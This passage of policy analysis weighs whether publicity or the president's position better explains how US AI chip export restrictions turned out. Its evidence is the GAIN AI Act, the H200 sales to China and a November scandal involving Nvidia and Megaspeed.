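One reading of these cases is that publicity lets majority opinion prevail over a concentrated interest. When few people are paying attention, a company with billions of dollars at stake can win through private meetings. A scandal makes voters more likely to notice, which gives politicians a reason to keep their distance from the company.

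The best evidence for this reading is the administration's treatment of Megaspeed. Officials had the warning in May and, by Caputo and Curi's account, Trump's approval too, but the Commerce Department did nothing for months. It then blacklisted the company less than three weeks after the November meeting. The president and the responsible officials were the same, so the publicity is a likely cause of the change. Another possible cause is that investigators learned more about Megaspeed over the summer.

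Publicity explains less of what happened in Congress. Senators had put the three bills into their defence text in July, and the scandal did not lengthen the 18-month ban they had chosen. Negotiators softened the MATCH Act and did not include a ban on H200 sales, although 58 percent of voters in American Compass's survey wanted to sell China no AI chips. The scandal's main effect was probably to persuade House leaders and Scott to accept provisions already in the Senate's text. Johnson's remarks and the timing of Scott's approval fit that explanation.

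The H200 decision also fits this reading poorly. It received plenty of news coverage and politicians in both parties attacked it, but the sales went ahead, so coverage alone was evidently not enough to stop them. The November affair was much easier to follow than a change in licensing policy because it involved an alleged spy and one of the world's best-known chief executives.

The other reading is that the president's position decides the outcome. The White House wanted the GAIN AI Act out of the defence bill, and the negotiators left it out. Trump wanted to allow H200 sales, and BIS began approving them. In 2026 Banks and Mast presented their ban as a way to put Trump's own policy on Blackwells into law. The results so far are consistent with Congress restricting exports about as much as Trump already had.

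Lawfare describes the struggle over AI OVERWATCH as partly one between Congress and the president over who controls export policy. The December text does take some of that control from Trump. Under it, he could not change his mind about Blackwell for 18 months and his administration could not drop the licences for remote access, so he did not simply get his way.

Trump's position is also difficult to determine. He reportedly approved action on diversion three times, but he met privately with Lutnick in between and told reporters in November that he understood both sides. If his view depends partly on whom he spoke to last, it can't be separated from lobbying. Huang, Lutnick and Bessent were all competing to influence him.

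The two readings are compatible if publicity and the president matter at different stages. In 2025 the White House helped stop a chip measure before the negotiators had agreed on a text, which did Trump little political harm. After the scandal, congressional leaders put chip limits into the final text of the defence bill that Congress passes every year. To stop the limits now, Trump would have to get the text changed at the last minute or veto the whole bill. This account fits all three cases, but it was written after the events, so the fit is only weak evidence for it.

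Three cases cannot show which factor mattered most, because too many things changed at once. Between the first case and the third, the subject became more prominent, the White House stopped openly supporting Nvidia's side, and supporters had another year to build a coalition. The cases also influenced one another, as some of the GAIN AI Act's ideas went into the H200 rule and the H200 decision prompted Mast's bill.

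The November affair was also unusual publicity because it brought new allegations about Nvidia's conduct and Chinese espionage, which could have changed lawmakers' views on the merits. A member who came to believe that Nvidia could not police its own customers had a reason to support tighter limits even if voters were not paying attention. Ordinary news coverage of chip exports might not have this effect.

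All three cases also became public disputes, so they exclude any bill that Nvidia persuaded a member of Congress not to introduce and any rule it persuaded a Commerce official not to propose. The cases could therefore understate the company's influence.

A vote on a specific H200 licence would better distinguish between the two readings. If many Republicans voted to block a sale that Trump had publicly defended, even after news coverage had faded, neither reading would explain the result well. If they voted to block it only during another scandal, that would strengthen the case for the publicity reading.
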